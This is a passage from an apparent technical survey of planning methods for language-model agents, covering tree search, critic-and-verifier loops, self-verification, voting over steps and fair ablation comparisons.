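Overall, LLaMA-33B with search solved 64% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 48%. This was a striking result in 2023, but search was not the only reason for it. A program gave RAP the list of legal moves and counted how many of the goal's conditions each state met, while GPT-4 had no such help. Even with this help, RAP scored almost the same as GPT-4 on the six-step problems. RAP also needed much more computation. If each of 20 rounds considers four moves at each of six steps, the model has to predict 480 results for one problem.

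*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula in a system called LATS, which takes real actions instead of predicting their results. LATS scores a new state by combining the model's rating of it with how often the model proposed the same action. After a failed run, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and later runs include that note in the prompt.

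On 100 questions that required facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5 got 32% right in a single attempt, 42% with the best of 250 attempts, and 63% with LATS, which made 50 runs and considered five options at each step. A successful search used about 173,000 tokens on average. However, the test environment reported whether each answer was correct, and the agent could use this to decide whether to keep trying. An agent in normal use would need its own goal test. In a simulated shop, LATS completed only three more tasks out of 50 than the best of 30 separate attempts.

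Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the scores. When Zhou's team removed the model's judgement of each state, accuracy on the Wikipedia questions fell from 63% to 37%. The underlying model also mattered. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts solved only 20% of the team's Game of 24 puzzles, while RAP solved 40% and LATS 44%.

### Going back on a real website

To try a second option, a search has to return to the state where it chose the first. This is easy in a text puzzle because the program can resend the earlier text to the model. A simulator can save and restore its state. A website usually offers only a back button, which may lose typed text or the position on the page.

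In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) recorded the actions that led to each page so that the search could return to it. To return to a page four actions from the start, their program resets the site and repeats those four actions. They could do this because they used copies of websites that they controlled. Their program couldn't reset a shop's real website, and repeating the actions there could submit the same form twice.

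Their program keeps a queue of pages and always continues from the most promising one. GPT-4o scores each page much as it does in WebDreamer, and the program averages 20 of these scores. It can examine up to 20 pages before committing to a sequence of actions, which can take 20 times as many model calls as acting directly. On 910 tasks involving images, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%. On 812 mostly text-based tasks, the rate rose from 15.0% to 19.2%. Another agent had already reached 45.7% on those tasks without search, so a developer in 2024 might have gained more by improving the agent itself.

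On a sample of 200 tasks, Koh and colleagues changed only the method of scoring pages:

| Scores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgement | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 judgements | 37.0% |
| True outcome | 43.5% |

Search with a single judgement raised the success rate by 4 points, and averaging 20 judgements added another 8.5. Even with perfect knowledge of success, the agent failed more than half the tasks. Search can only choose among the actions the model proposes, and here it could look at most five actions ahead.

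They also compared search with a simpler use of the same computing power, in which the agent completes several runs and GPT-4o picks the best. The success rate of this method levelled off at 30% after about seven runs. Search that examined up to five pages used about as much computing power as five runs and completed 32% of tasks, at most a few more than the repeated runs did. The advantage was clearer at 20 pages, where search completed 37% and further runs no longer helped the simpler method.

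Neither method is safe if an action has permanent effects. For example, a search that tries out placing an order makes a real purchase. Koh and colleagues suggest blocking such actions with a classifier or hand-written rules, or simulating them with a world model, as WebDreamer does. *WebOperator* (2025) takes the type of action into account and adds safeguards to backtracking. With GPT-4o and a budget of 20 steps, it completed 54.6% of the same 812 tasks, compared with 37.2% for WebPilot, an earlier search agent. The systems differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better search.

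### Let a program keep track of the states

If the rules are available, the model doesn't have to predict states during the search. In *What's the Plan?*, Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo in five planning domains. It correctly described the state after a series of actions 69% of the time and picked the one legal action from four 71% of the time. Their system, SimPlan, therefore uses classical planning software for both tasks and a small language model, trained on planning problems, to estimate how likely each legal action is to be a good one.

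SimPlan always continues from the partial plan with the lowest cost, where

cost = −(1/*n*) Σ ln P(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ₋₁, goal).

This is the average surprise of the *n* actions so far. Averaging stops the search from rejecting a plan just because it is long. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the tempting first move, B onto C, 0.3 to moving C to the table, and 0.1 to moving C onto B. Their surprise values are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, so SimPlan explores B onto C first. The only legal move from there is to take B off again, which restores the starting position. The simple planning loop got stuck here, but SimPlan discards plans that return to a state it has already visited, so it tries moving C to the table next. Hirsch and colleagues report that SimPlan clearly outperformed earlier planners based on language models, though block stacking was still one of its two hardest domains.

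Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, went further and removed the model from the search entirely. The model writes one function that lists the possible next states and another that tests the goal, and an ordinary search program does the rest. For the Game of 24, the two functions are short:

```
function next_states(numbers):
    for every pair (a, b) in numbers:
        rest = numbers without a and b
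        for result in [a+b, a-b, b-a, a*b, a/b, b/a]:  # skip division by zero
            yield rest + [result]

function goal_test(numbers):
    return numbers == [24]
```

Four numbers allow at most 36 first steps, each followed by at most 18 second steps and then 6 third steps, for a total of 3,888 sequences. A computer can try them all in a fraction of a second. With code of this kind, Katz's team solved every problem in four collections after only a few calls to the model. The earlier methods they compared it with needed hundreds of thousands of calls and solved fewer problems. If the two functions are right, the search is complete, meaning it will find a solution whenever one exists.

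A person had to help the model correct its code. *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2025) replaced that person with feedback from unit tests and still solved every problem, with models of various sizes. As with any world model written in code, if a rule is missing, the program thoroughly searches the wrong problem. The method also needs rules that someone can write down and few enough states for a program to explore.

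### Search inside the chain of thought

Reasoning models do a similar search over alternative steps in their own text, and nobody has to program it. During reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more likely and that of failed ones less likely.

Suppose the model checks its work and goes back after a mistake in 10% of its attempts. Half of those attempts succeed, compared with 20% of the others, so the average success rate is 23%. Attempts with checking do 27 points better than average and the rest do 3 points worse, so training makes checking more common, even though no one labels any step as a check. The model must already check its work occasionally, because this kind of training can only strengthen behaviour that appears in some attempts. When DeepSeek trained a precursor to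 its R1 model this way, the chains of thought grew longer and the model began to re-examine earlier steps.

Search run by an outside program can also produce training data. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes systems that run a tree search, train the model on the search records, and repeat the process with the improved model. The model gradually learns to do in one chain of thought what the program did with many model calls.

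This inner search is more flexible than one run by a program. The model can drop an idea halfway through a sentence, or identify a shared cause of two failures. But it has no queue of untried options. When it goes back, it has to retrieve or reconstruct the earlier state, and it may make mistakes.

### What the chains of thought show

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) turned the chains of thought that models wrote during a game tournament into search trees. Models with larger trees tended to win more often. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ran at high instead of medium reasoning effort, its trees grew and it won more games. The weights were the same, so the extra reasoning must have helped. But the larger trees may not have been the reason, because the high setting also gave the model more room to evaluate positions and check its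 work. The models' planning was still short-sighted.

Chains of thought on planning tasks contain more than search. For example, when Gemini 3.1 Pro clears every block onto the table before building, it hardly needs to explore alternatives. Corrêa and colleagues found a mixture of such tricks and more general problem-solving. When they replaced the names in the tasks with random strings, Gemini wrote far more, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it seems to need much less reasoning when the words are familiar.

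GPT-5 solved 205 of the 360 tasks set by Corrêa's team, while GPT-4.1 solved 20. The team thinks training for reasoning is the likely cause. This fits the results, since every model that solved more than 100 tasks was a reasoning model and neither of the two weakest was. But GPT-5 may also differ from GPT-4.1 in its size, its data and the rest of its training, and OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to say with confidence which differences explain the gain. Even if reasoning training is the cause, the gain could come from tracking the state better, learning standard procedures or searching. A cleaner test would compare one model's results on the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 would have suited this because its base model is public, but the study tested R1 and not the base model.

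### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that this inner search breaks down as problems get harder. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

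The models handled small towers, but their accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, or 255 moves. They broke rules or repeated earlier positions. They also wrote less once a puzzle was too hard for them to solve. On the easiest puzzles, models without a long chain of thought often did better.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test measured the ability to write out very long lists. It reported that several models, when asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. The full list would have 32,767 moves. The paper also objected to measuring difficulty by the number of moves, because the Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for every move, while a much shorter block-stacking plan may require a choice among many moves at each step. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), some of Apple's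 puzzles had no solution, so failure on those is not evidence about reasoning.

The Tower of Hanoi program is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because it appears in many textbooks and a model can write it from memory. The authors also called their tests preliminary. But they were right that even a small error rate makes a long list of moves likely to fail. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would complete all 1,023 moves for ten disks only about 36% of the time.

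The Apple researchers answered that random sampling of words was not the main cause. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely next word, it still collapsed at eight disks. With sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. This rules out bad luck in the sampling, but errors could still have accumulated, because the most likely move can also be wrong. In the block puzzles, removing sampling made R1 collapse at four blocks instead of 30.

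The better reply is that models also failed on short puzzles, including a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves and a checkers puzzle that takes 24. Length is a poor explanation for these failures, and the objection about impossible puzzles doesn't apply because both puzzles have solutions.

The models of early 2025 therefore had real weaknesses, but the dispute produced no evidence of a fixed limit. GPT-5, a later model, wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps, which shows that a model can write a very long list of moves correctly, at least when they follow a pattern.

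In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model running without a long chain of thought, got the first 22 moves of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi right. On move 23 it put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is illegal. It continued for another 40 lines and then output a false statement that all the disks had reached their destination. A harness with a few lines of checking code would have caught the illegal move immediately and the false statement at the end.

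### When outside search still helps

No published test seems to compare a strong reasoning model with an outside search on the same planning tasks using the same amount of compute. Most recent studies compare search methods with each other, often using small models, and they show that outside search easily wastes compute.

*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that an earlier form of tree search got worse at school mathematics and the Game of 24 when it used many more tokens. The paper's remedy includes sequential halving, which divides a round of trials equally among the candidates, drops the worse half, and repeats. With eight candidates and 240 trials, each candidate gets 10 trials, the best four get 20 more each, and the last two get another 40 each.

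Mahila and Maurya (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, compared two methods on mathematics problems with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. One method, which merges similar partial solutions to save work, found candidate answers quickly but discarded so many paths that it could run out of options with much of its budget left. Search can also keep too many similar paths. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) reports that continuations from the same point often differ only in wording, in both planning and mathematics, and recommends branching only where the model is uncertain.

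Backtracking selectively can also save tokens. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) solved more small crosswords than Tree of Thoughts with fewer tokens, although the comparison used a version of Tree of Thoughts cut from 100 search steps to 20.

Each wasted branch uses more computation with a reasoning model. If each call takes 10,000 tokens, the 275 calls in the earlier example take 2.75 million. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, lists heavy computation and unreliable scores as the two main obstacles, and notes that strong models already tend to overthink simple questions. Few researchers now work on search for long tasks. It accounts for nine of the 182 planning papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues, who argue that the difficulty has moved from choosing a search strategy to judging each branch accurately and with little computation.

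For a strong model and a task whose rules fit in the prompt, it makes sense to try a higher reasoning setting before building a search outside the model. External search is more promising when the model can't predict what an action will do. Reasoning alone can't determine whether a shop has an item in stock or a patch passes the tests, but an agent can try several actions and compare the real results, provided it can undo each action. External search can also help a small model that proposes good steps but often ranks them badly.

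A search program can also show that no plan exists. For example, when the table has room for only two stacks of blocks, a program can check all four reachable arrangements and report that the goal is impossible. A reasoning model may reach the same conclusion, but a user can't tell from its answer whether it checked every possibility or stopped looking.

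## Check whole plans and return the errors

Outside search requires judging every partial plan. A developer with a good verifier can take a simpler approach and let the model write the whole plan, then check it with the verifier and send the model a list of errors.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) named this arrangement LLM-Modulo. A language model generates a plan, and separate programs called critics check it. The errors they find go into the next prompt. The loop ends when the plan passes every critic or the loop reaches a set limit.

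```
function plan_with_critics(request, critics, limit):
    plan, errors = none, none
    repeat up to limit times:
        plan = ask_model("Write or repair the plan.", request, plan, errors)
        errors = format_errors(plan)
        if errors is empty:
            errors = everything the critics find wrong with plan
        if errors is empty: return plan
    return failure
```

One critic that replays the plan and runs the goal test is enough for the three blocks. Suppose the model first proposes the tempting plan, moving B onto C and then A onto B. The critic returns "Step 2 moves A, but C is on A." The model then proposes moving C to the table, then A onto B, then B onto C, and the critic returns "Step 3 moves B, but A is on B." The model swaps the last two steps and the plan passes. A critic can also return less, such as a bare "wrong, try again", or more, such as every error at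 once or a suggested repair.

Hard critics check matters of fact, such as preconditions, budgets and timetables, and the loop returns a plan only when all of them accept it. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge style or preference. If the hard critics are sound, every plan returned is valid under the rules they apply, though a faulty goal test will still accept a good plan for the wrong task. The loop isn't guaranteed to return a plan, because the model may never propose a valid one.

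People help write the critics, once for each domain, and help clarify each request. Kambhampati's team keeps people out of the loop itself because reading draft after draft would take too long and would bring back the Clever Hans problem.

The paper concedes that a classical planner may need orders of magnitude less computing on the problems it can solve, and the loop is meant for the rest. A developer can add a budget check, which is a single sum, without finding a formal language that expresses the entire trip. The paper compares this with planning for NASA missions, where each specialist can at best say that they have no objection.

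With VAL as the critic, GPT-4 solved 82% of block-stacking problems and 70% of logistics problems within 15 rounds. With one attempt and one worked example, it had solved 34% and 14%. It still solved only about 10% of block problems with disguised names, because it rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan.

The paper is better known for a broader claim, that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". Its evidence included a finding that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid, and an argument that a system can't be reasoning if it spends the same time on every word, since harder questions should take longer.

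Later results have made the claim about planning outdated. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working alone, did about as well on competition tasks as the best classical planner. The argument about time doesn't apply to reasoning models either, because they can write far more text for a hard problem than for an easy one. The claim about verification is less settled.

### When the model checks its own plan

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds: block stacking with ordinary names, block stacking with disguised names, the Game of 24, and graph coloring, in which the solver colors the points of a network so that no two linked points share a color.

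In one version, GPT-4 criticized its own answers and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In another, a sound program checked each answer and reported the first error. In the simplest version, the program checked the answers, but GPT-4 received only the original question again, with no feedback.

| | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program reports first error | Plain retrying, 15 tries | Plain retrying, 25 tries |
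|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Block stacking | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Block stacking, disguised | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Self-critique lowered three of the four scores, although two of the drops were only a few problems. The clear drop was in graph coloring. In a separate test of its checking, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, often citing links that didn't exist. A loop with such a checker discards right answers and eventually stops on a wrong one. Self-critique helped on ordinary block stacking, where GPT-4 rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans.

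The sound program raised every score, and plain retrying kept most of the gain. Retrying also uses fewer tokens per round, because the prompt doesn't fill up with old attempts. Stechly's team concludes that the content of the feedback matters little. That fits three of the rows, but not ordinary block stacking, where GPT-4 scored 87% when told which step failed first, 60% when told only that the plan was wrong, and 68% with plain retrying.

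Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a much better result from self-critique in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They had Gemini 1.5 Pro plan, criticize and revise for up to ten rounds. Its success rate on 600 block-stacking problems rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model took a majority vote over five critiques. Feedback from VAL would have brought the rate to 91.5%.

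The wording of the critique prompt accounted for most of the difference. The full version gave the rules and told the model to look up each action's preconditions, check that they hold, and write out the resulting state. The team removed parts of the prompt one after another and tested each version on 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks. Before any critique, Gemini solved about 56% of them.

| What the critique prompt contained | Solved after ten rounds |
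|---|---|
| The rules and the three instructions | 79.5% |
| The three instructions without the rules | 74.4% |
| Only a request to verify each action | 64.0% |
| Only a request to verify the plan, reasoning step by step | 57.5% |

A general request to check the plan therefore helped very little. The gain came from making the model write a rollout and check the preconditions at each step, as a verifier program does. This may partly explain the disagreement with Stechly's results, but the models also differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5%, while the much smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve at block stacking. Most of the remaining mistakes were wrong plans that the model accepted.

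All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with reasoning models. Reasoning models may gain less from a separate round of critique, since they often check their work before answering. They also still make mistakes as judges. The best of the 20 models in *AgentProcessBench* was a reasoning model, and it mislabelled 18% of the steps it judged.

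### The arithmetic of retrying

If a share *p* of a model's plans is valid, the tries are independent and the verifier is sound, the chance of getting a valid plan within *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At GPT-4's 12% success rate, at least one of 15 independent tries will succeed about 85% of the time. A planner that usually fails can therefore be quite useful if a reliable checker can identify its correct plans.

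Now suppose the checker accepts every valid plan but also a share *f* of the wrong ones. Among the plans it accepts, the valid share is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) *f*).

If a checker reviews 1,000 plans and accepts all 120 valid ones and a fifth of the 880 wrong ones, it accepts 176 wrong plans, and only 41% of the plans it accepts are valid. A fifth is realistic, since GPT-4 accepted 64 of 345 wrong block-stacking plans in Stechly's test.

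With the bad checker, extra tries don't raise the share of accepted plans that are valid. Its loop still looks more dependable, because it returns a plan within 15 tries 99.5% of the time, while the loop with the sound verifier gives up on 15% of its tasks. For 95% of accepted plans to be valid, the checker could accept no more than about 0.7% of invalid plans.

A weak checker does less harm when the planner is strong. If 68% of plans are valid, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the competition tasks, 91% of the plans the same checker accepts are valid.

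The 85% is too optimistic, though, because the tries are not independent. A problem that defeats the model once will probably defeat it again. Stechly's results make it possible to see how much this matters:

| | One attempt | 15 tries, if independent | 15 tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 93% | 40% |
| Block stacking | 40% | over 99% | 68% |
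| Block stacking, disguised | 4% | 46% | 9% |

The formula gives an upper limit whenever some tasks are harder for the model than others. A developer should directly measure success after several tries on the tasks that matter before setting the maximum number of tries for the loop.

### Travel and scheduling

Travel planning is the usual test of this loop outside formal puzzles. A typical request in the TravelPlanner benchmark is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person on a $1,400 budget. The planner has to choose flights, meals, sights and rooms from a database without breaking any rule.

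*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4-Turbo on 180 travel-planning requests. The model satisfied every constraint in 4.4% of them on its own and in 20.6% with up to ten rounds of criticism. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 0% to 5%. It reached 1.1% when told only about format errors, 1.6% when told only about violations of hard constraints, and 2.8% when told only about violations of common-sense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant. Partial criticism helps less because a plan fails if any error remains.

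A larger study, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), added three scheduling tasks from another benchmark, Natural Plan. The model has to find a time that is free in several calendars, arrange meetings with friends across a city, or order the stops on a tour of up to ten cities to fit the available flights.

| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
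|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| City tours | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meetings | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

These gains came from using the benchmarks' own grading code as critics, so the models revised their plans with feedback from the same code that scored them. Few developers can arrange this. The code can also miss part of the goal. In the meetings task, the goal is to see as many friends as possible, but the critic checks only that each planned meeting is feasible, so it would pass a plan to meet one friend out of ten. However, GPT-4-Turbo wrote critics that, after small corrections, worked as well as the originals, so checking code need not take much work to write.

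The loop could do little for the hardest tasks. Of 200 tours with ten cities, GPT-4o solved none alone and six with critics.

Some simple changes may have helped more than further rounds would have. If a critic rejects an apartment because it has a seven-night minimum and the traveller is staying for five, that apartment can never work, so the harness can delete it from the options in the next prompt. Deleting such options raised GPT-4o's score on TravelPlanner from 21.1% to 36.1%, but barely helped the smaller GPT-4o-mini. For calendar scheduling, Gundawar and colleagues also found that naming the first error worked about as well as listing all of them, and that both worked better than rejecting the plan without giving a reason. Results were similar in ordinary block stacking.

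By 2026 a strong model hardly needs the loop for Natural Plan. La Malfa and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 93% on calendars, 84% on meetings and 98% on city tours, and call the benchmark saturated. GPT-5.4 scored 83% and 85% on the first two but only 5% on the tours. That score is so far below the others that it may reflect format or grading as much as planning, especially since a small model graded the answers by comparing them with a reference.

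Travel planning remains unsolved. In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that systems that use a solver score well above TravelPlanner's first GPT-4 agent, which scored 0.6%. But their newer benchmark is much harder. It has 533 solvable requests and 267 impossible ones, all based on an invented but consistent database of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars. A program grades each plan on nine dimensions, and a plan counts only if it passes every one that applies.

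The best of 15 models, GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests, compared with 6.6% for the median model. GPT-5.6 did well on most of the things a critic could easily check, passing at least 86.7% of the time on eight of the nine dimensions. It passed only 46.3% of the time on needs that a traveller implies without stating, such as the facilities a disabled guest or a family with children would require.

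A fixed table in the benchmark lists the facilities each kind of traveller needs, and the model has to infer them. Some of the failures may therefore be cases where the model inferred different needs from those in the table. Still, a critic with a similar list could report a missing lift as easily as an overspent budget, although it is hard for a developer to know what to put on the list.

### Checking by acting

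Coding agents usually check a plan by carrying it out. They edit a copy of the project, run the tests, read the failures and edit again. Kambhampati and colleagues count unit tests and simulators as critics, and say that automatic programming has always worked this way because it never had a ready-made solver.

A test run can expose problems that a critic misses, such as a library whose behaviour changed last month, because the critic only compares the plan with the rules it was given. The agent can skip prediction if a failed attempt uses few resources, the tests detect the failures that matter, and the harness can restore the earlier state. Version control can restore files, but it can't undo sending a customer the wrong invoice.

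A planner whose plans are valid 12% of the time fails about seven times, on average, before its first success. Seven failed test runs may take only a few minutes, but seven failed attempts at a bank transfer could lose a lot of money, and a sound verifier that checks the account afterwards can detect the loss but not prevent it.

Kambhampati's team makes a related criticism of earlier claims that agents can plan. Many of those agents worked in simulated worlds where no mistake makes the goal unreachable, so the agent can keep trying until something works. Success under those conditions is little evidence that an agent can plan when it has only one chance.

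Before taking an irreversible action, the agent has to check the plan all the way to the goal. Suppose an agent booking a trip pays for a non-refundable room and then discovers that no flight arrives that day. The payment met all its preconditions, so only a check of the whole plan would have caught the mistake.

Most tasks allow a mixture. The agent can take the reversible steps first, such as searching for flights and holding a fare. It can test a risky change on a copy, as engineers do when they run a database migration on a backup. Before paying, it checks the complete plan against the latest information, because seats can sell out after the first check. If no sound critic covers the payment, a person should approve it.

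### A million steps by vote

When no program can check a step and it isn't safe to find mistakes by carrying it out, a planner can ask the model for the same step several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't write a long chain of thought.

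MAKER makes a separate call for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the present position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the position it leads to. The program keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and, in the worst case, all its errors agree on one wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote with probability

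1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ).

The chance of a perfect run is the chance that voting picks the right move, raised to the power of the number of moves. If each vote is right 99.9% of the time, a single vote per move gives practically no chance of finishing a million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes raises that chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the method can handle such long runs. The team used a lead of three, so the run took more than three million model calls.

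The program also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding them mattered mainly because confused answers tended to go wrong on the same moves, and voting can't correct errors that the answers share.

This result is weaker evidence of planning than it sounds, because the prompt supplied the winning strategy and the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a step. MAKER only had to carry out the plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle too, but they wanted to test reliable execution.

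Voting also requires that the right answer be more likely than any wrong one at every step, and that errors be mostly independent. Both conditions held for the Tower of Hanoi. In two runs over 10,000 random steps, the model never got the same step wrong in both runs. Even so, one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that these conditions fail in the checkers puzzle from the Apple tests, in which two rows of pieces have to change places. The prompt again gave the strategy. Most moves were easy, but with 12 or more pieces on each side, o4-mini got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same trouble with 15. Both models ran at low reasoning effort.

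Voting lowers accuracy on such a move. If the model picks the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, voting until one move leads by three votes selects the right move 23% of the time. Requiring a ten-vote lead reduces that to 2%.

Their remedy is to give the model slightly more context when the votes on a move disagree. The model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before, and the program takes a vote on the move that these predictions share. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to notice the mistake. With this change, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, while single-step calls failed beyond 11. The hard moves also differed from model to model, so votes from several models might work better than more votes from one.

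A developer who wants to use voting should therefore look for the worst steps before relying on average accuracy. With 13 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 195 moves. Suppose a model gets 194 of them right 99.9% of the time and the remaining one right 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 99.6%, for which the formula with a lead of three gives almost certain success, but the actual chance is 23%.

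## Test whether the added parts are worth their cost

Voting, search, simulation and repeated checking all use extra model calls. If an agent scores higher after a developer adds one of them, the improvement may come from the added part itself or only from the extra computing, which a few plain retries could also have provided. A comparison can separate these explanations if everything except the added part stays the same, including the amount of computing.

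### Designing a fair comparison

A single run of each version is weak evidence for choosing between them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks. One led by 0.054, entirely because it scored 0.3 higher on one task. When Jarmak ran each configuration three more times, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared. Jarmak also cites a study of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which scores varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted. Many published improvements are no larger than this variation.

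A fair comparison meets these conditions:

- Both versions use the same model version, settings, tools, time limits and grader.
- They attempt the same tasks, none of which the developer used while building the agent.
- They differ in one part.
- Each version attempts every task several times. Jarmak suggests three as a minimum.
- The simpler version may spend the cost of the added part on more reasoning or more retries.
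- The developer decides beforehand how large a gain would justify the part.

*Co-Sight Harness* (2026), which tests an agent for long business tasks, comes close to this ideal. One experiment adds parts one at a time to a plain agent, and another removes them one at a time from the full system. Both use 120 cases, 13 repetitions, a fixed model version and a random running order.

Each part is worth testing both by adding it to a plain agent and by removing it from the full system, because two parts may do the same job. For example, a precondition check and an automatic display of the state might each prevent the same illegal moves. Either one would then help the plain agent, but removing just one from the full system would change nothing. A developer who only removed parts one at a time might wrongly conclude that both were useless.

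Comparing results task by task gives more information than comparing totals. Suppose an agent solves 52 of 100 tasks without a part and 60 with it. If the part fixed 10 failures and broke 2 successes, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If it fixed 28 and broke 20, the figure would be about 31%. This calculation, McNemar's test, ignores the tasks on which the versions agree. In the second case, the developer should also find out why the part caused 20 new failures.

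A planner without the added parts deserves a serious attempt. Jarmak cites evidence that, on short programming problems, retrying could match more elaborate agents at a fraction of the cost. When Stechly's team tested GPT-4, retrying also gave most of the benefit of a verifier's feedback.

Some parts pay for themselves. In *HarnessPro* (2026), removing the planner from a coding harness lowered its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro from 79% to 73% and raised the average cost of a task from $1.26 to $1.42. The cost per solved task therefore rose from about $1.59 to $1.95. When a part does raise the cost, a developer should keep it only if

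(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *v* > *c*₁ − *c*₀,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the success rates without and with the part, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the costs per attempt, and *v* is the value of a success instead of a failure. If a checker raises success from 80% to 85% and costs an extra 50 cents per attempt, it is worth having when *v* is more than $10. That is a high price for tidying a spreadsheet and a low one for avoiding a wrong payment.

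Savings measured in one harness may not carry over to another. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), the same method of controlling reasoning effort cut costs much more in DeepSeek's harness than in Claude Code, even though the model and tasks were the same.

Careful comparisons can be expensive. One full run of the system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) cost about $2,400, so the paper mostly analyses a single run instead of rerunning the system with parts removed. Analysing a single run can show which of several judges picks the best answer from a fixed set, but not how the parts affect one another.

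### Text notes against executable world models

The most informative comparison of this kind uses ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules the agent isn't told. It has to discover what its actions do and how to win, in as few actions as possible. The score, out of 100, combines the levels it completes with how efficiently it plays compared with people new to the game.

Sergey Rodionov had already built an agent for these games that combined several of the parts described in earlier sections, but could not tell which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, therefore compared four versions of an agent based on OpenAI's Codex:

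1. The text version keeps written notes on how the game works.
2. The executable version also has to maintain a program that simulates the game, along with code for planning.
3. The simplification version adds regular prompts to replace special cases in the program with general rules.
4. The verification version adds a fixed layout for the program and tools that replay every recorded action. The program has to reproduce each settled screen exactly, cell by cell.

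Each version played 25 public games once with each of two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average score, followed by millions of tokens used. Input tokens, which cost less than output tokens, count for less in these totals.

| Model and effort | Text notes | Executable model | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (81) | 33.54 (66) | 30.60 (127) | 39.16 (148) |
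| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 (98) | 44.72 (104) | 53.10 (177) | 53.72 (204) |
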